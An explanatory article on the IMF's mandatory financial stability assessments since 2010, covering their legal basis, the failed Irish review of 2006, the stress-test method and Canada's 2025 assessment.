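# Mandatory IMF financial stability assessments for systemically important jurisdictions since 2010

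## IMF financial sector reviews before they became compulsory

In 1999 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) began reviewing how well countries' financial sectors would withstand a crisis. Participation was voluntary at first, and the United States and China had not yet had a review when the 2008 banking crisis began. In September 2010 the IMF made periodic reviews mandatory for the 25 jurisdictions whose financial sectors matter most to the rest of the world. The requirement has covered 47 jurisdictions since 2021.

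The IMF is an organization of about 190 member countries. It is best known for lending to governments that have run short of foreign currency, but it also has a standing duty to monitor its members' economic policies, which it calls surveillance. Bilateral surveillance examines a single country, while multilateral surveillance examines how countries' policies affect the world economy. The Executive Board makes the decisions. Its directors together represent every member, and their votes carry different weights, with the American director's carrying the most. The Managing Director heads the staff and chairs the Board.

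The IMF conducts bilateral surveillance mainly through Article IV consultations, which most countries have every year. They are named after the article of the IMF's founding treaty that requires members to take part. A staff team visits the country, collects data and discusses policy with officials, then returns to headquarters and writes a report for the Executive Board to debate (IMF 2006). The Managing Director summarizes the directors' views, and the IMF sends the summary to the country's government.

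The Latin American crises of the 1980s grew out of macroeconomic imbalances, but those of the 1990s, especially in Asia, began largely inside financial systems. In response, the IMF and the World Bank created the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) in 1999 to review national financial systems in depth. Legally, an FSAP review was technical assistance, meaning expert help provided only at a member's request. According to *The Financial Sector Assessment Program After Ten Years* (2009), a review of the program by IMF and World Bank staff, it was made voluntary so that governments would treat the process and its findings as their own.

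In developing and emerging economies the IMF and World Bank sent a joint team, and in advanced economies the IMF went alone. A first assessment brought an average of 16 staff and consultants to the country, for missions of about 20 days. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Bilateral Surveillance* notes that this is a much bigger undertaking than a consultation. The team gave the government its findings in a confidential memorandum. IMF staff then wrote a shorter report on the risks to stability, the Financial System Stability Assessment (FSSA), which the Executive Board discussed alongside the Article IV report. The World Bank wrote its own report on the development of the financial sector.

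### Who took part, and who did not

More governments volunteered for reviews than the staff could assess in any one year, so the IMF and the World Bank ranked the requests, with a country's importance to the world financial system as a leading criterion. By August 2009, more than two-thirds of the members had completed a first assessment.

A 2005 review had set a target of about five years between assessments, but the IMF (2010) put the actual average at six to seven. Of the 19 countries in the Group of Twenty (G20), the forum of the largest economies, 15 had completed a first assessment and only four of those had gone on to a formal update, according to a tabulation by the IMF and World Bank. India's single assessment dated from fiscal 2001. Argentina's was never finished because a crisis interrupted it. China, Indonesia and the United States had had none.

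The IMF could prioritize important countries only among those that requested a review. The American authorities did not agree to one between 2004 and 2007, although the IMF asked repeatedly, according to its Independent Evaluation Office. In August 2009, a year after the worst of the crisis began, staff were still preparing the first assessments of both the United States and China. The IMF completed the American one in 2010 and the Chinese one in 2011.

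The evaluators regretted the lack of an American review and suggested that in, say, 2005, specialists looking at the whole system might have caught some of what was building up. But they were not confident that a review would have raised the alarm, and reviews elsewhere give little reason for confidence. In Britain, the team that carried out a follow-up review in February 2006 noticed the growth of subprime mortgages and the banks' reliance on borrowing from wholesale markets, but still described the banking system as one of the strongest among advanced economies. The team in Switzerland did better, warning about the borrowing and foreign exposure of the two largest banks in May 2007, just before the trouble started. Yet that year's Article IV report was more optimistic than the specialists had been, so even a good assessment could have too little influence on the surveillance that members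 were required to undergo.

Larry Promisel, a consultant, independently reviewed the program's performance for the background volume of the IMF and World Bank's *The Financial Sector Assessment Program After Ten Years* (2009). He found that Seychelles was the only country with an emergency IMF loan arrangement in June 2009 that had never taken part in the program. This can be read as evidence that the program succeeded in reaching vulnerable countries, or that it gave them little protection. Promisel leaned toward the first reading but listed many faults in the program.

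Some of the faults lay in the stress tests, which estimated how banks would fare in a severe but plausible downturn. The shocks were often too mild, because national authorities worried that a harsh scenario might itself set off a bank run and assessors had trouble imagining one. Each team looked at one country, so dangers from abroad got little attention. Teams also liked to open their reports with something positive, and some left their most serious concerns out of the executive summary. Promisel also doubted that the usual FSAP methods would have uncovered the problems with American subprime mortgages.

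### Ireland in 2006

Ireland volunteered for a first assessment in 2000 and an update in 2006, and it did everything the program required. In the update, the IMF concluded that the country's banks were sound.

By 2006 Irish house prices had more than quadrupled in ten years, and the banks were funding the boom by borrowing abroad. An FSAP team spent just under two weeks in Dublin that March. The Houses of the Oireachtas' *Report of the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis* (2016), the Irish parliament's report on the later collapse, reprints much of the resulting FSSA. The team saw that credit was growing rapidly and that household debt was among the highest in Europe relative to national income, but it concluded that "the outlook for the financial system is positive" and presented its recommendations as enhancements to a system without fundamental weaknesses.

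Much of this confidence came from stress tests. The Irish central bank ran one set, and eleven large lenders ran another on their own books. The harsher of the two main scenarios combined a sharp housing downturn with a large rise in interest rates, heavy withdrawals of deposits and a fall in share prices. In the team's model, this raised the volume of bad loans by 80 percent. Because Irish banks had hardly any bad loans to begin with, the increase did little damage, and no bank fell below the minimum capital ratio of 8 percent. A separate calculation assumed that house prices fell by 40 percent and that the share of mortgages in trouble rose from 0.45 to 5 percent. The banks had enough capital to absorb those losses as well.

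*The IMF's Role in Ireland* (Donovan 2016) compares these figures with what happened. House prices fell by some 51 percent from peak to trough, and commercial property fell further. Bad loans of all kinds peaked at almost 25 percent of bank lending. So the assumption about how many borrowers would stop paying was badly wrong, while the assumed fall in prices was not absurdly small. Support for the banks cost the Irish state €64.1 billion before any recoveries, or 40 percent of annual national output, according to IMF figures that the Houses of the Oireachtas reprinted. In December 2010 the government asked the IMF for a loan of about $30 billion.

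The biggest single reason Donovan gives for the team being so wrong is that the stress tests left out loans to commercial property developers, which did more than household mortgages to ruin the banks. The team had also asked for detailed supervisory data but did not receive it, and it had no opportunity in Dublin to go through the lenders' own test results with them. It did not question the working methods of the Irish regulator either. Later inquiries found that the regulator had been reluctant to look closely at what the banks were doing.

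Some of this is hindsight, since Donovan accepts that nobody could have predicted that funding would dry up worldwide in 2007 and 2008. But there had been warnings of a property crash. In a 2000 Article IV report, IMF staff pointed out that no industrial country in the previous twenty years had seen price rises on the Irish scale without a later fall. In a 2007 paper, the Dublin economist Morgan Kelly used the history of house prices in rich countries since 1970 to argue that Irish prices could drop by 40 to 60 percent after inflation. An official told the finance minister in a briefing that the paper was "nothing new".

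The Executive Board welcomed the Irish assessment in July 2006. Patrick Honohan, who led an official inquiry into the collapse, later described it as an "unwarrantedly favorable report" and thought it had been unhelpful because it came from an authoritative international body. Several Irish officials told Donovan that they remembered finding it comforting. A mistaken review may in that respect be worse than none, since people who would rather not act can cite it.

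Iceland had a similar experience. In August 2008, when its banks had grown to nearly ten times the size of its economy, an IMF staff assessment reported that stress tests suggested the system was resilient. The three largest banks failed that October. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found it strange that the Article IV report, written by a different IMF team and also issued in August, was rather alarming.

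Both governments had volunteered for their reviews. A compulsory program could cover a country that kept declining to take part, as the United States had, but it would not by itself make stress tests tougher or supply missing data.

### From promise to obligation

The crisis made governments willing to commit to more frequent assessments. The G20 countries promised one every five years, according to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program*, a set of answers to common questions. Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) made a similar commitment. The FSB, which dates from 2009, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main financial centers. The five-year interval was demanding because most of these countries had managed only one assessment in a decade.

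The Executive Board was not yet ready to make assessments compulsory. On September 21, 2009, it discussed the ten-year review, in which IMF and World Bank staff proposed keeping participation voluntary and reorganizing the work. Joint missions would remain the norm in developing and emerging economies, but the IMF could now assess stability alone, and the World Bank could assess development alone, in separate "modules". The changes were meant to make assessments more frequent and clarify each institution's responsibilities.

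Directors recognized that it was awkward for the voluntary FSAP to feed into mandatory surveillance. Some wanted to make the FSAP part of surveillance immediately. According to the IMF's summary of the meeting (IMF 2009), most did not, because staff and money were limited and they feared that governments would no longer see the assessments as their own. They did stress that all systemically important economies should take part.

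The modules probably mattered more than they seemed to at the time. A full FSAP review ranged from bank capital to poor households' access to bank accounts, and the IMF could hardly have made all of that a condition of membership. A module confined to stability was much closer to what the treaty already allowed the IMF to monitor. When the Board later made assessments compulsory, it modelled them on the stability module and left the World Bank's development assessments voluntary.

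In April 2010, during a wider debate about modernizing surveillance, the Board agreed in principle to consider making stability assessments mandatory for members with systemically important financial sectors. The IMF explained later that year that its best tool for examining a financial system was voluntary, infrequent, and separate from the Article IV consultation. The changes of 2009 had partly fixed this, but the crisis called for something more decisive. On September 21, 2010, exactly a year after most directors had preferred to keep participation voluntary, the Board made the assessments compulsory for 25 jurisdictions.

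Twenty of the 25 jurisdictions had already accepted a five-year assessment cycle before the IMF imposed one. Fifteen were G20 countries, according to the IMF's announcement (2010), and the other five (Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland) were members of the FSB. The United States had changed its position the most. It had refused every request up to 2007, but by 2009, while participation was still voluntary, it was preparing for its first assessment.

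## What "mandatory" means in the 2010 decision

The Executive Board made stability assessments compulsory through Decision No. 14736-(10/92), which it amended in 2013 and 2021. A government whose financial sector is on the IMF's list must discuss that sector with IMF staff at regular intervals. It does not have to publish the resulting report or act on the advice, and it may lawfully withhold some of the data staff would want for a stress test.

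### The decision, paragraph by paragraph

The 2021 text, an appendix to the IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review*, has ten paragraphs. Paragraph 1 restates duties that the IMF and its members already have under Article IV of the Articles of Agreement, the IMF's founding treaty. Paragraph 2 gives the reason for treating some members differently. Instability in a country with a systemically important financial sector is especially likely to disrupt exchange rates and harm the wider system, so its financial policies deserve "heightened scrutiny". Paragraph 3 states that the decision "does not impose new obligations on members" and leaves the scope of their existing ones unchanged.

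Under paragraph 4, the Managing Director, in consultation with the Board, identifies the members subject to mandatory assessment. The selection method uses the size of a member's financial sector and its interconnectedness, meaning the extent of the sector's links with other countries. Since 2021 the method has had two cut-offs. Jurisdictions above the higher one are due for assessment every five years, and those between the two are due every ten years.

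The decision's only requirements are in paragraph 5. A member on either list "shall engage in a financial stability assessment". For that purpose, it must consult with the IMF, and its authorities must make themselves available for discussions with the staff.

Under paragraph 6, the discussions cover the main near-term risks to financial stability, the quality of supervision and related policy, the country's readiness for a crisis and, where relevant, effects on other countries. Under paragraph 7, the staff summarize their findings in an FSSA, which the Board will "normally" discuss together with the Article IV report. Paragraph 8 sets the deadlines, and paragraph 9 contains a special rule for countries that have handed financial policy to a supranational body. Paragraph 10 provides for a review of the decision at least every five years.

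The Board left standards assessments voluntary. These grade a country in detail against an international code, such as the Basel rules for bank supervision. In the 2010 debate, directors underlined that governments could go on declining them, according to the IMF's *Public Information Notice (PIN) No. 10/135* (2010). The boundary is slightly blurred because the IMF's press release described the compulsory part as including an evaluation of supervision "against international standards", a phrase missing from the decision itself. Presumably a team can use the Basel rules as a yardstick to judge a supervisor, so long as it does not insist on grading the country rule by rule.

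### The 2013 amendment on spillovers

According to the IMF's summary, the original 2010 decision covered only bilateral surveillance, and the assessment had three elements. This left an odd gap, since in bilateral surveillance the IMF mainly checks whether a member is keeping its own economy stable, and the Board had singled these countries out because their troubles could hurt others.

The IMF's legal department explained the difficulty in *The Fund's Mandate* (2010), seven months before the decision. A country's domestic policies might damage other economies without disrupting its own balance of payments, the record of its transactions with the rest of the world. The rules then in force did not let staff address such damage in bilateral surveillance.

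The Board changed those rules in July 2012 with the IMF's *Decision on Bilateral and Multilateral Surveillance* (2012), known as the Integrated Surveillance Decision, which allowed staff to use Article IV consultations for multilateral surveillance too. In December 2013 the Board aligned the 2010 decision with this change, according to the IMF's *Press Release No. 14/08* (2014). Assessments now cover the effects of a member's financial policies on other countries (spillovers) when these could significantly influence global stability.

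The IMF gained the right to raise the subject, but under the 2012 decision it "may not and will not require a member to change its policies" for the good of the international monetary system. It can suggest alternatives only if they would also promote the member's own stability. The IMF's lawyers had warned that requiring members to adjust domestic policies for the system's sake would take a treaty amendment and "a significant surrender of national sovereignty".

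### Five years, loosely counted

IMF staff first proposed an assessment about every three years. They based this on a review of the literature and industry practice, according to the abstract of their August 2010 background paper in the IMF's *Policy Papers*. The Managing Director proposed to the Board that assessments take place every five years. The IMF reported that a number of directors would still have preferred three years, but most supported five or were willing to accept it, and many pointed out that it matched the promise already made by members of the Financial Stability Board.

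The directors who wanted an assessment every three years got a small concession. The Managing Director may encourage a member to have one after three to five years, but the member can refuse. In deciding whether to encourage an assessment, the Managing Director takes into account the date of the last one, any new legislation that might affect the financial sector, and the best use of staff time.

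The gap between assessments can also exceed five years. Under paragraph 8, the Board should discuss a new FSSA by the deadline for the first Article IV consultation after the fifth anniversary of its previous discussion. If the Board discussed a country's FSSA in July 2020 and the country has a consultation due every June, the anniversary falls in July 2025 and the new FSSA is due by June 2026, almost six years after the last one. Newly listed countries get the same allowance, counted from the day of listing. A country that joined the ten-year list in May 2021 has until its first consultation deadline after May 2031.

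The IMF only "expects" members to meet even these dates. Its lawyers had told the Board in February 2010 that members could depart from expectations of this kind without legal consequences. They had also said the Board could adopt a stricter rule, under which missing a deadline could be grounds for finding a member in breach of the treaty, but the Board chose the softer wording.

The IMF gives itself the same latitude, because its review of the decision every five years is also an expectation. After the December 2013 amendment, the Board did not update the list until May 2021, when a few directors recalled that IMF policy required periodic reviews.

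### Compulsory without a new duty

The IMF announced in 2010 that it was making assessments mandatory, but under paragraph 3 members have no new obligations. Both statements are defensible, though reconciling them takes some work.

The argument begins with Article IV, in which each member undertakes to "collaborate with the Fund and other members" to promote a stable system of exchange rates. In particular, each member must endeavor to direct its policies toward orderly growth with reasonable price stability, and seek to foster orderly economic and financial conditions. The IMF must oversee whether members do this, and it can hardly do so without talking to them, so members have to consult. The Articles do not specify how long a consultation lasts, how many specialists come or how closely they look at the banks, and the lawyers concluded that the IMF has "broad latitude" over the design.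 The Board may therefore decide that a proper consultation includes a stability assessment wherever a financial collapse would do the most harm abroad. IMF staff described the assessment in 2021 as an application of "a member's existing obligation to consult".

The 2010 decision is much like a tax authority starting to audit large firms on their premises after years of accepting their paper returns. The firms already had to report their income truthfully, but now they must also accept auditors on site for several weeks.

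In 2006 the American government could decline an FSAP review and remain in good standing. After September 2010, a refusal could be a breach of treaty. The "no new obligations" disclaimer is right about the source of the duty, which is old, but it is misleading about what changed for a reluctant government, because the duty now requires new conduct. A finance ministry deciding whether to let the assessors in will care mostly about that conduct.

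The legal basis is also weaker for domestic policies, which include bank regulation. Article IV expressly obliges members to consult the IMF about their exchange rate policies, but the IMF's lawyers derive the duty to consult about domestic policies from the general promise to collaborate. They also describe the IMF's authority in domestic matters as "derivative", because it exists only because domestic conditions can affect the balance of payments and the international monetary system. A skeptic could object that the powers of a deposit insurer are only distantly related to exchange rates, but banking crises do upset exchange rates, and members had long discussed their financial sectors in ordinary consultations. Most directors accepted in 2010 that the change fitted the existing mandate, though some wanted a broader debate about how far that mandate extended over financial stability.

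If the duty was already in the treaty, the Board could act by an ordinary decision, and no national parliament had to ratify anything. But the Board could then demand only what would help it check compliance with Article IV.

### What a government must do and what it may decline

Taking part in discussions is compulsory. Officials have to meet the staff and talk about the subjects in paragraph 6.

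Members must give the IMF data, but the obligation has limits. Article IV requires them to provide the information the IMF needs for surveillance over exchange rate policies. In practice, the IMF relies on a broader provision, Article VIII, section 5, which the IMF's *Strengthening the Effectiveness of Article VIII, Section 5* (2003) quotes in full. The provision lets the IMF require any information it "deems necessary for its activities" and lists twelve items as a minimum, including gold production, foreign trade, national income and price indices. The IMF must take into account what a member is able to supply, and no member has to provide information "in such detail that the affairs of individuals or corporations are disclosed".

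Stress tests work best with figures for each bank, but because banks are corporations, a government can take part in the assessment and comply with the treaty while refusing to provide those figures. According to the IMF's lawyers, removing this exception would require a treaty amendment. The Articles do allow the IMF to obtain further information by agreement. The US Code has a matching limit. The president can compel anyone to supply what the IMF requests under Article VIII, but the government may not pass it on in detail that discloses a person's affairs.

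Most governments now provide more data than they are required to. The IMF reported that by 2021 virtually all of them shared confidential supervisory data for bank stress tests. IMF staff still had limited access to the figures that the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, collects on the world's most important banks, and they rarely saw records of individual transactions. They occasionally got around this by working jointly with officials who had access, sharing computer code so that the IMF team never handled the data itself.

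All this depends on goodwill. If the 2010 decision had been in force in 2006, the team that did not get detailed data in Dublin would have had no stronger legal claim to the figures for individual banks.

The government decides whether to publish the assessment. Under paragraph 7, the Executive Board discusses it, so the directors who represent other countries see the findings, but the public may not. The IMF's 2021 review refers to "cases where the FSSA is published", and even then the IMF's transparency policy allows market-sensitive passages to be removed. The Articles separately allow the IMF to publish a report to a member on conditions that tend to produce a serious disequilibrium in the balance of payments, a power that the IMF's index to the treaty lists under Article XII, section 8. A critical assessment of a country's bank supervisors would normally fall well short of that threshold.

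A member also does not have to follow the advice. The lawyers call its duties over domestic policy "soft" because they require best efforts and no particular result. In the Integrated Surveillance Decision, the IMF adopted a principle that members should avoid domestic policies that cause domestic instability, but classed it as a recommendation. A member that ignores the principle is not presumed to be in breach, and it gets the benefit of any reasonable doubt. A government could still violate Article IV through reckless policies, but not merely by disagreeing with an FSSA about how much capital its banks need.

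### Hong Kong

Hong Kong was on the first list even though it is not an IMF member. It is a special administrative region of China with its own currency and financial regulators. The IMF has held annual consultation discussions with its authorities since October 1990, when Hong Kong was still under British rule. In 2010, IMF staff counted four territories that were subject to Article IV surveillance in this way.

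The decision covers territories only briefly. Paragraph 8 ties the deadline for "the financial sector of a territory of a member" to the Board's consultation discussion on that territory, but paragraph 5, which imposes the obligation, mentions only the member and its authorities. The natural reading is that China must undergo two assessments, one for the mainland and one for Hong Kong, and that Hong Kong officials must take part in the second. If they refused, the IMF would presumably complain to Beijing, since China is the party to the treaty. Such a dispute is unlikely, because Hong Kong had accepted five-yearly assessments before they became mandatory.

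### The euro area

Twelve of the 32 jurisdictions on the five-year list use the euro, and their governments have given up much of their authority over their own banks. The Single Supervisory Mechanism, led by the European Central Bank, now handles supervision, and the Single Resolution Mechanism deals with failing banks. The German government therefore cannot fully tell IMF staff how well the largest German banks are supervised. The European Central Bank can, but it is not an IMF member and has no obligations under the Articles.

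Under paragraph 9, which the Board added in 2021, countries remain responsible for policies that a union-level institution conducts on their behalf, a rule that already applied to ordinary consultations. In the IMF's 2021 review, staff reasoned that members must make sure the IMF can do its work, and that it cannot complete a consultation with a country until it has had an opportunity to assess the policies the country has delegated. Staff therefore carry out a separate assessment with the euro area institutions. This assessment follows a five-year cycle, the shortest that applies to any of the countries concerned, and becomes an integral part of each listed country's own FSSA. National assessments continue because governments still have considerable authority over smaller banks, other financial firms and markets.

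The IMF had assessed the euro area before, as a voluntary exercise. In a euro area report issued under the new rule, the IMF describes the assessment as part of its bilateral surveillance of the member countries.

Under paragraph 9, staff "will conduct" an assessment with the supranational institutions, but no sentence obliges those institutions to cooperate. The arrangement therefore depends on the European Central Bank's willingness to take part. If the bank declined, the IMF could not complete its consultations with a dozen governments. Those governments would have good reason to press the bank to change its mind, but European Union law forbids them to influence how it carries out its tasks.

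### If a member refuses

A government could avoid an assessment without refusing outright by repeatedly saying that the time was not right, because paragraph 5 is binding but the deadlines are expectations. The IMF's rules for this situation are in Decision No. 15106-(12/21), which the Board adopted in February 2012 and has amended twice. *Proposed Steps to Address Excessive Delays in the Completion of Article IV* contains the text of the decision, which covers both late consultations and late assessments.

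If discussions with the staff are still incomplete twelve months after the deadline, the Managing Director writes to the member and, where appropriate, reminds it of its obligation to consult. The Managing Director writes again every twelve months, but can postpone a letter in exceptional circumstances such as war or an extreme natural disaster, or when other countries disagree about whether to recognize the government.

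Once a member is eighteen months late, the IMF names it in a public list, which it must publish at least every six months with the reason for each delay. The country in the earlier example, whose last FSSA reached the Board in July 2020, would be late from June 2026, could expect a letter in June 2027 and would qualify for the public list in December 2027, nearly seven and a half years after its previous assessment. For a country on the ten-year list, the gap could be twelve and a half years.

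After 18 months, the staff also informally brief the Executive Directors on the country's financial sector. They repeat the briefing every 60 months for a late assessment, compared with every 12 months for a late consultation. The IMF announces that a briefing took place, but it can publish the documents only if the member asks for publication and is cooperating to end the delay.

The rules on delay provide for no further steps. A flat refusal to consult would in principle breach Article IV, and the treaty's penalties for breaches escalate from loss of access to IMF loans to compulsory withdrawal from the organization. In 2003, IMF staff wrote that the severity of these penalties had contributed to a reluctance to apply them to members that withheld or misreported data. The staff proposed milder steps for such cases, including a statement of concern and a declaration of censure, but the 2012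 rules on late assessments include neither.

Losing the right to borrow is in any case a weak threat to most of the countries with the most important financial sectors, because they do not expect to need the money. The IMF's *Global Oversight*, a chapter in its history of the 1990s, says that such countries "could freely ignore the Fund's counsel, and often did" if they were willing to risk international disapproval. For them the main sanction is the public list, which the IMF was still issuing in February 2026. The list has to give reasons, so a rich country at peace would need an acceptable one.

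## What an assessment examines and how it is carried out

In a stability assessment, IMF staff estimate the main near-term risks to a country's financial system, judge how well the authorities regulate and supervise it, and examine whether they could manage a crisis. Staff have worked this way since 2009, the year before assessments became compulsory.

The assessment team sets priorities with a Risk Assessment Matrix, a table of the main dangers facing the country's financial system. It draws up the table with the economists who handle the country's Article IV consultation, then discusses the scope with the authorities. A good result in the previous assessment can justify a narrower one. The IMF gives the example of Singapore, where a team carried out three full standards assessments in 2013 and ranked the country's regulation among the best in the world, so the 2019 team could concentrate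 on cross-border links and financial innovation.

### Risks, supervision and crisis planning

To gauge near-term risks, the assessors study the financial system's structure, how fast lending and property prices are growing, how much households and companies owe, and how trouble could spread from one part of the system to others. They use banks' accounts, the returns that banks file with supervisors, and conversations with officials and firms. Their main tool is the stress test, and IMF staff run their own because they consider this essential to an independent judgment. Since 2015, assessors have also looked more often at insurers, pension funds and investment funds. They judge the system as a whole and do not vouch for individual firms, and they leave out some risks, including fraud.

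In the second part, the assessors ask whether supervisors have enough power, money and independence, and whether they use them. They look at practice as well as law, such as how often inspectors examine banks closely and whether fines are paid, because a country can modernize its rules and still apply them weakly. They also consider how well the agencies work together, the quality of their published analysis, and monetary policy.

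If the government agrees to a standards assessment, the team grades the country's supervisors on each principle of the standard. Otherwise, the team reviews selected topics without grades. Graded assessments have become less common, and by 2021 a typical FSAP review contained about one. Some authorities may regret this, since 60 percent of those the IMF surveyed in 2019 counted grading among the program's most useful features.

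The third part covers what would happen if a large bank failed. The assessors check whether the authorities could restructure or close it while keeping its essential services running, whether the deposit insurer could pay customers promptly, and how the central bank would lend to a bank that was short of cash. They judge these arrangements mainly against a 2011 Financial Stability Board code on dealing with failing firms and an international set of principles for deposit insurance. Much of the evidence concerns untested powers and plans, so the assessors' conclusions are harder to check than a capital ratio.

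### A stress test step by step

A hypothetical bank has lent $150 billion in mortgages and has $12 billion of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Regulators compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total that gives safe government bonds little weight and risky loans much more. The bank's risk-weighted assets are $100 billion, so its capital ratio is 12 percent, above the minimum of 4.5 percent.

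The team first writes a recession scenario with specific figures for output, unemployment, interest rates and house prices over three years. Statistical models fitted to past data use these figures to estimate loan defaults. Suppose they predict that borrowers will default on 10 percent of the bank's loans, or $15 billion.

The bank can recover part of this money by selling the houses. The IMF's *Canada Financial Sector Assessment Program Technical Note on Systemic Risk Analysis* (2025) gives a formula for the share of a defaulted loan that a bank loses:

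loss share = 1 − (1 − starting loss share) × (house prices in the scenario ÷ house prices at the start)

If the bank would lose 20 percent of a defaulted loan today and house prices fall by a quarter, the loss share becomes 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40 percent. The bank then loses 40 percent of $15 billion, or $6 billion.

The bank still earns interest and fees during the recession. Suppose these leave $2 billion after costs, taxes and dividends. The bank then has 12 + 2 − 6 = $8 billion of capital. Its risk-weighted assets rise to $110 billion because the borrowers who are still paying have become riskier, and its capital ratio drops to 7.3 percent. The minimum is $4.95 billion, so the bank passes with about $3 billion to spare. Under Canadian rules it would have to restrict its dividends because its ratio is below the 8 percent threshold.

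The result depends heavily on the predicted defaults. With everything else unchanged, the bank would fall below the minimum if a little over 15 percent of its loans defaulted. If 20 percent defaulted, its ratio would be 1.8 percent. The Irish banks passed in 2006 largely because the models predicted too few defaults.

### Canada's assessment of 2025

Canada's most recent assessment took thirteen months from the first mission to the Board's decision. The IMF's *Canada Financial System Stability Assessment* (2025) lists a team of 16 IMF staff and three outside experts. The team held a virtual scoping mission in June 2024 and the main missions in October–November 2024 and February 2025. It met the governor of the Bank of Canada, the heads of the federal and Québec regulators, banks and auditors, among others. Scoping remotely and holding the main missions in person matches what IMF staff recommended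 in 2021, while the pandemic was still restricting travel. In a 2020 survey, 62 percent of respondents from the department that runs the program said remote missions were less effective than normal ones, mostly because it was harder to build rapport and discuss sensitive matters.

Canada's financial institutions hold assets worth more than seven times the country's annual output, and six banks own 94 percent of banking assets. Canadian households owe more relative to national output than households in any other G7 country. At the end of 2024, about 60 percent of mortgages were due for renewal by 2026, probably at higher interest rates.

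The team tested the six banks and Desjardins, a large Québec cooperative, against a breakdown in world trade. In the scenario, Canadian output falls by 4.8 percent over two years, unemployment reaches 9.6 percent, house prices drop by 25 percent, and share prices drop by 33 percent. The team calculated the seven lenders' combined capital ratio both in this scenario and under the IMF's forecast for the economy. The technical note breaks down the scenario's effect on the ratio.

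| Percent of risk-weighted assets | Expected path | Severe downturn |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio in 2024 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Net interest income | +12.1 | +11.6 |
| Fees and other income | +9.3 | +8.6 |
| Operating costs | −14.6 | −14.8 |
| Loan losses | −2.1 | −5.8 |
| Taxes | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Dividends | −2.3 | −0.6 |
| Change in risk-weighted assets | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| Other | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Capital ratio in 2027 | 15.7 | 11.5 |

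(Because of rounding, the columns may not add up exactly.)

At its lowest point, the combined ratio is 2.3 percentage points below where it started. All seven banks stay above both the 4.5 percent minimum and the 8 percent threshold for dividends. Loan losses are 3.7 points higher than on the expected path, but lower taxes and dividends offset about 2.5 points of that. The team assumed that banks would keep paying out the same share of their profits, so dividends would fall with profits. Banks that maintained their dividends in a slump would end up with less capital.

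The team also varied its assumptions. When it included losses on the banks' securities, the ratio fell to 10.4 percent in 2026. When it used its most pessimistic default model for each type of loan, the ratio was 9.8 percent in 2027. All seven lenders stayed above 8 percent. The Bank of Canada ran the same scenario through its own model and got broadly comparable results.

These checks are less reassuring about mortgages than about other lending. The team projected that the probability of default would reach 0.9 percent for uninsured mortgages and 1.4 percent for insured ones, but advised caution because the data covered only a short period. According to the technical note, Canada has never had a severe housing crisis, so models built on its history may underestimate how sharply defaults can rise in one. Unlike the Irish stress tests, the Canadian exercise included commercial property loans,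 which together with business loans accounted for a large part of the projected losses.

A bank can also fail by running out of cash, so the team tested for that separately. Regulators require banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover expected withdrawals over 30 days of stress. The seven banks had 136 percent of the required amount in October 2024. They stayed above 100 percent when the team assumed heavy withdrawals by ordinary depositors, but fell somewhat below it when large professional lenders withdrew their money. In a second exercise with 20 scenarios of increasing severity, the banks ran short of cash within three months only in the three harshest.

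Insurers and pension funds also withstood the tests. No life insurer fell below its regulatory threshold. More than a quarter of the 40 pension plans tested had a funding deficit by the third year, though this would not have required immediate extra contributions. The team also estimated bank losses from wildfires, a first for an FSAP review, and called the results exploratory.

Canada agreed to have its federal bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), graded in full against the Basel rules. The assessors thought well of its methods but wanted more frequent and deeper examinations of banks. They found that shortages of staff and money had affected its work on core subjects such as credit risk. Banks and other supervised firms pay for OSFI, but the finance minister must approve its budget. Legal barriers make it hard for federal and provincial supervisors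 to share confidential information, and no agency is explicitly responsible for monitoring risks to the system as a whole.

The assessors considered Canada's crisis management arrangements for banks mature. The main gap was in the arrangements for insurers, because no authority is responsible for dealing with one that fails, and the law on winding them up is out of date. Federal deposit insurance covers up to 100,000 Canadian dollars per depositor in each category of account at each institution, and this limit was last updated in 2005, according to the IMF's *Canada* (2025), a technical note on crisis preparedness.

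The report lists 24 key recommendations, with the responsible agencies and a time limit for each. Four are due within a year, including the closer examinations of banks and a process for handling a cyberattack on the whole financial system. Fourteen are due in one to three years, including giving supervisors more control over their budgets. The other six are due in three to five years and include harmonizing deposit insurance across the country and creating a regime for failing insurers.

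The report also records the authorities' objections. They said the advice on supervisors' independence and budgets was "not feasible" in a parliamentary system where ministers are accountable. They also considered a joint federal and provincial mechanism for acting on systemic risks impractical, and compulsory harmonization of deposit insurance unrealistic. These objections concern Canada's constitution more than its banks, and a team of financial specialists has no special authority on constitutional questions.

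An FSAP team hands over its confidential memorandum at the end of the last mission, according to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)*. The team assessing Canada then completed the FSSA on July 1, 2025. In the meantime, the trade dispute with the United States had worsened, and the IMF had lowered its forecasts for Canada. The team kept its scenario, which was based on forecasts from October 2024, because it was still much harsher than the new forecasts. It also cited a Bank of Canada study in which 25 percent tariffs in both directions did less damage to the economy than the scenario did.

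The Executive Board concluded Canada's assessment on July 18, 2025, without a formal discussion (IMF 2025). It uses this procedure when it agrees that it can consider a proposal without meeting. Under the 2010 decision, the Board would normally discuss an FSSA together with the Article IV report, but Canada's next Article IV consultation did not reach the Board until January 16, 2026, according to the IMF.

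Canada consented to publication, and the FSSA came out in August 2025. The IMF's *Systemic Risk Oversight and Macroprudential Policy* (2026), one of the supporting technical notes, did not appear until April 2026, nine months after the Board had finished.

### How assessors reach confidential data

The IMF cannot demand figures for individual banks, but most governments provide them. The simplest way is to give the IMF team access to the supervisors' files. In Canada the team used returns that banks had filed with OSFI and its Québec counterpart, confidential figures on what the big banks owed each other, and records of individual mortgages. The mortgage records dated from September 2023, more than a year before the main missions. The team also collected data directly from pension plans to test whether they could meet sudden demands for cash.

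Other governments allow access to data only in a dedicated room. Team members may have to spend much of their time there entering figures by hand, which the IMF says can add significantly to the cost. During the pandemic they could not enter the rooms.

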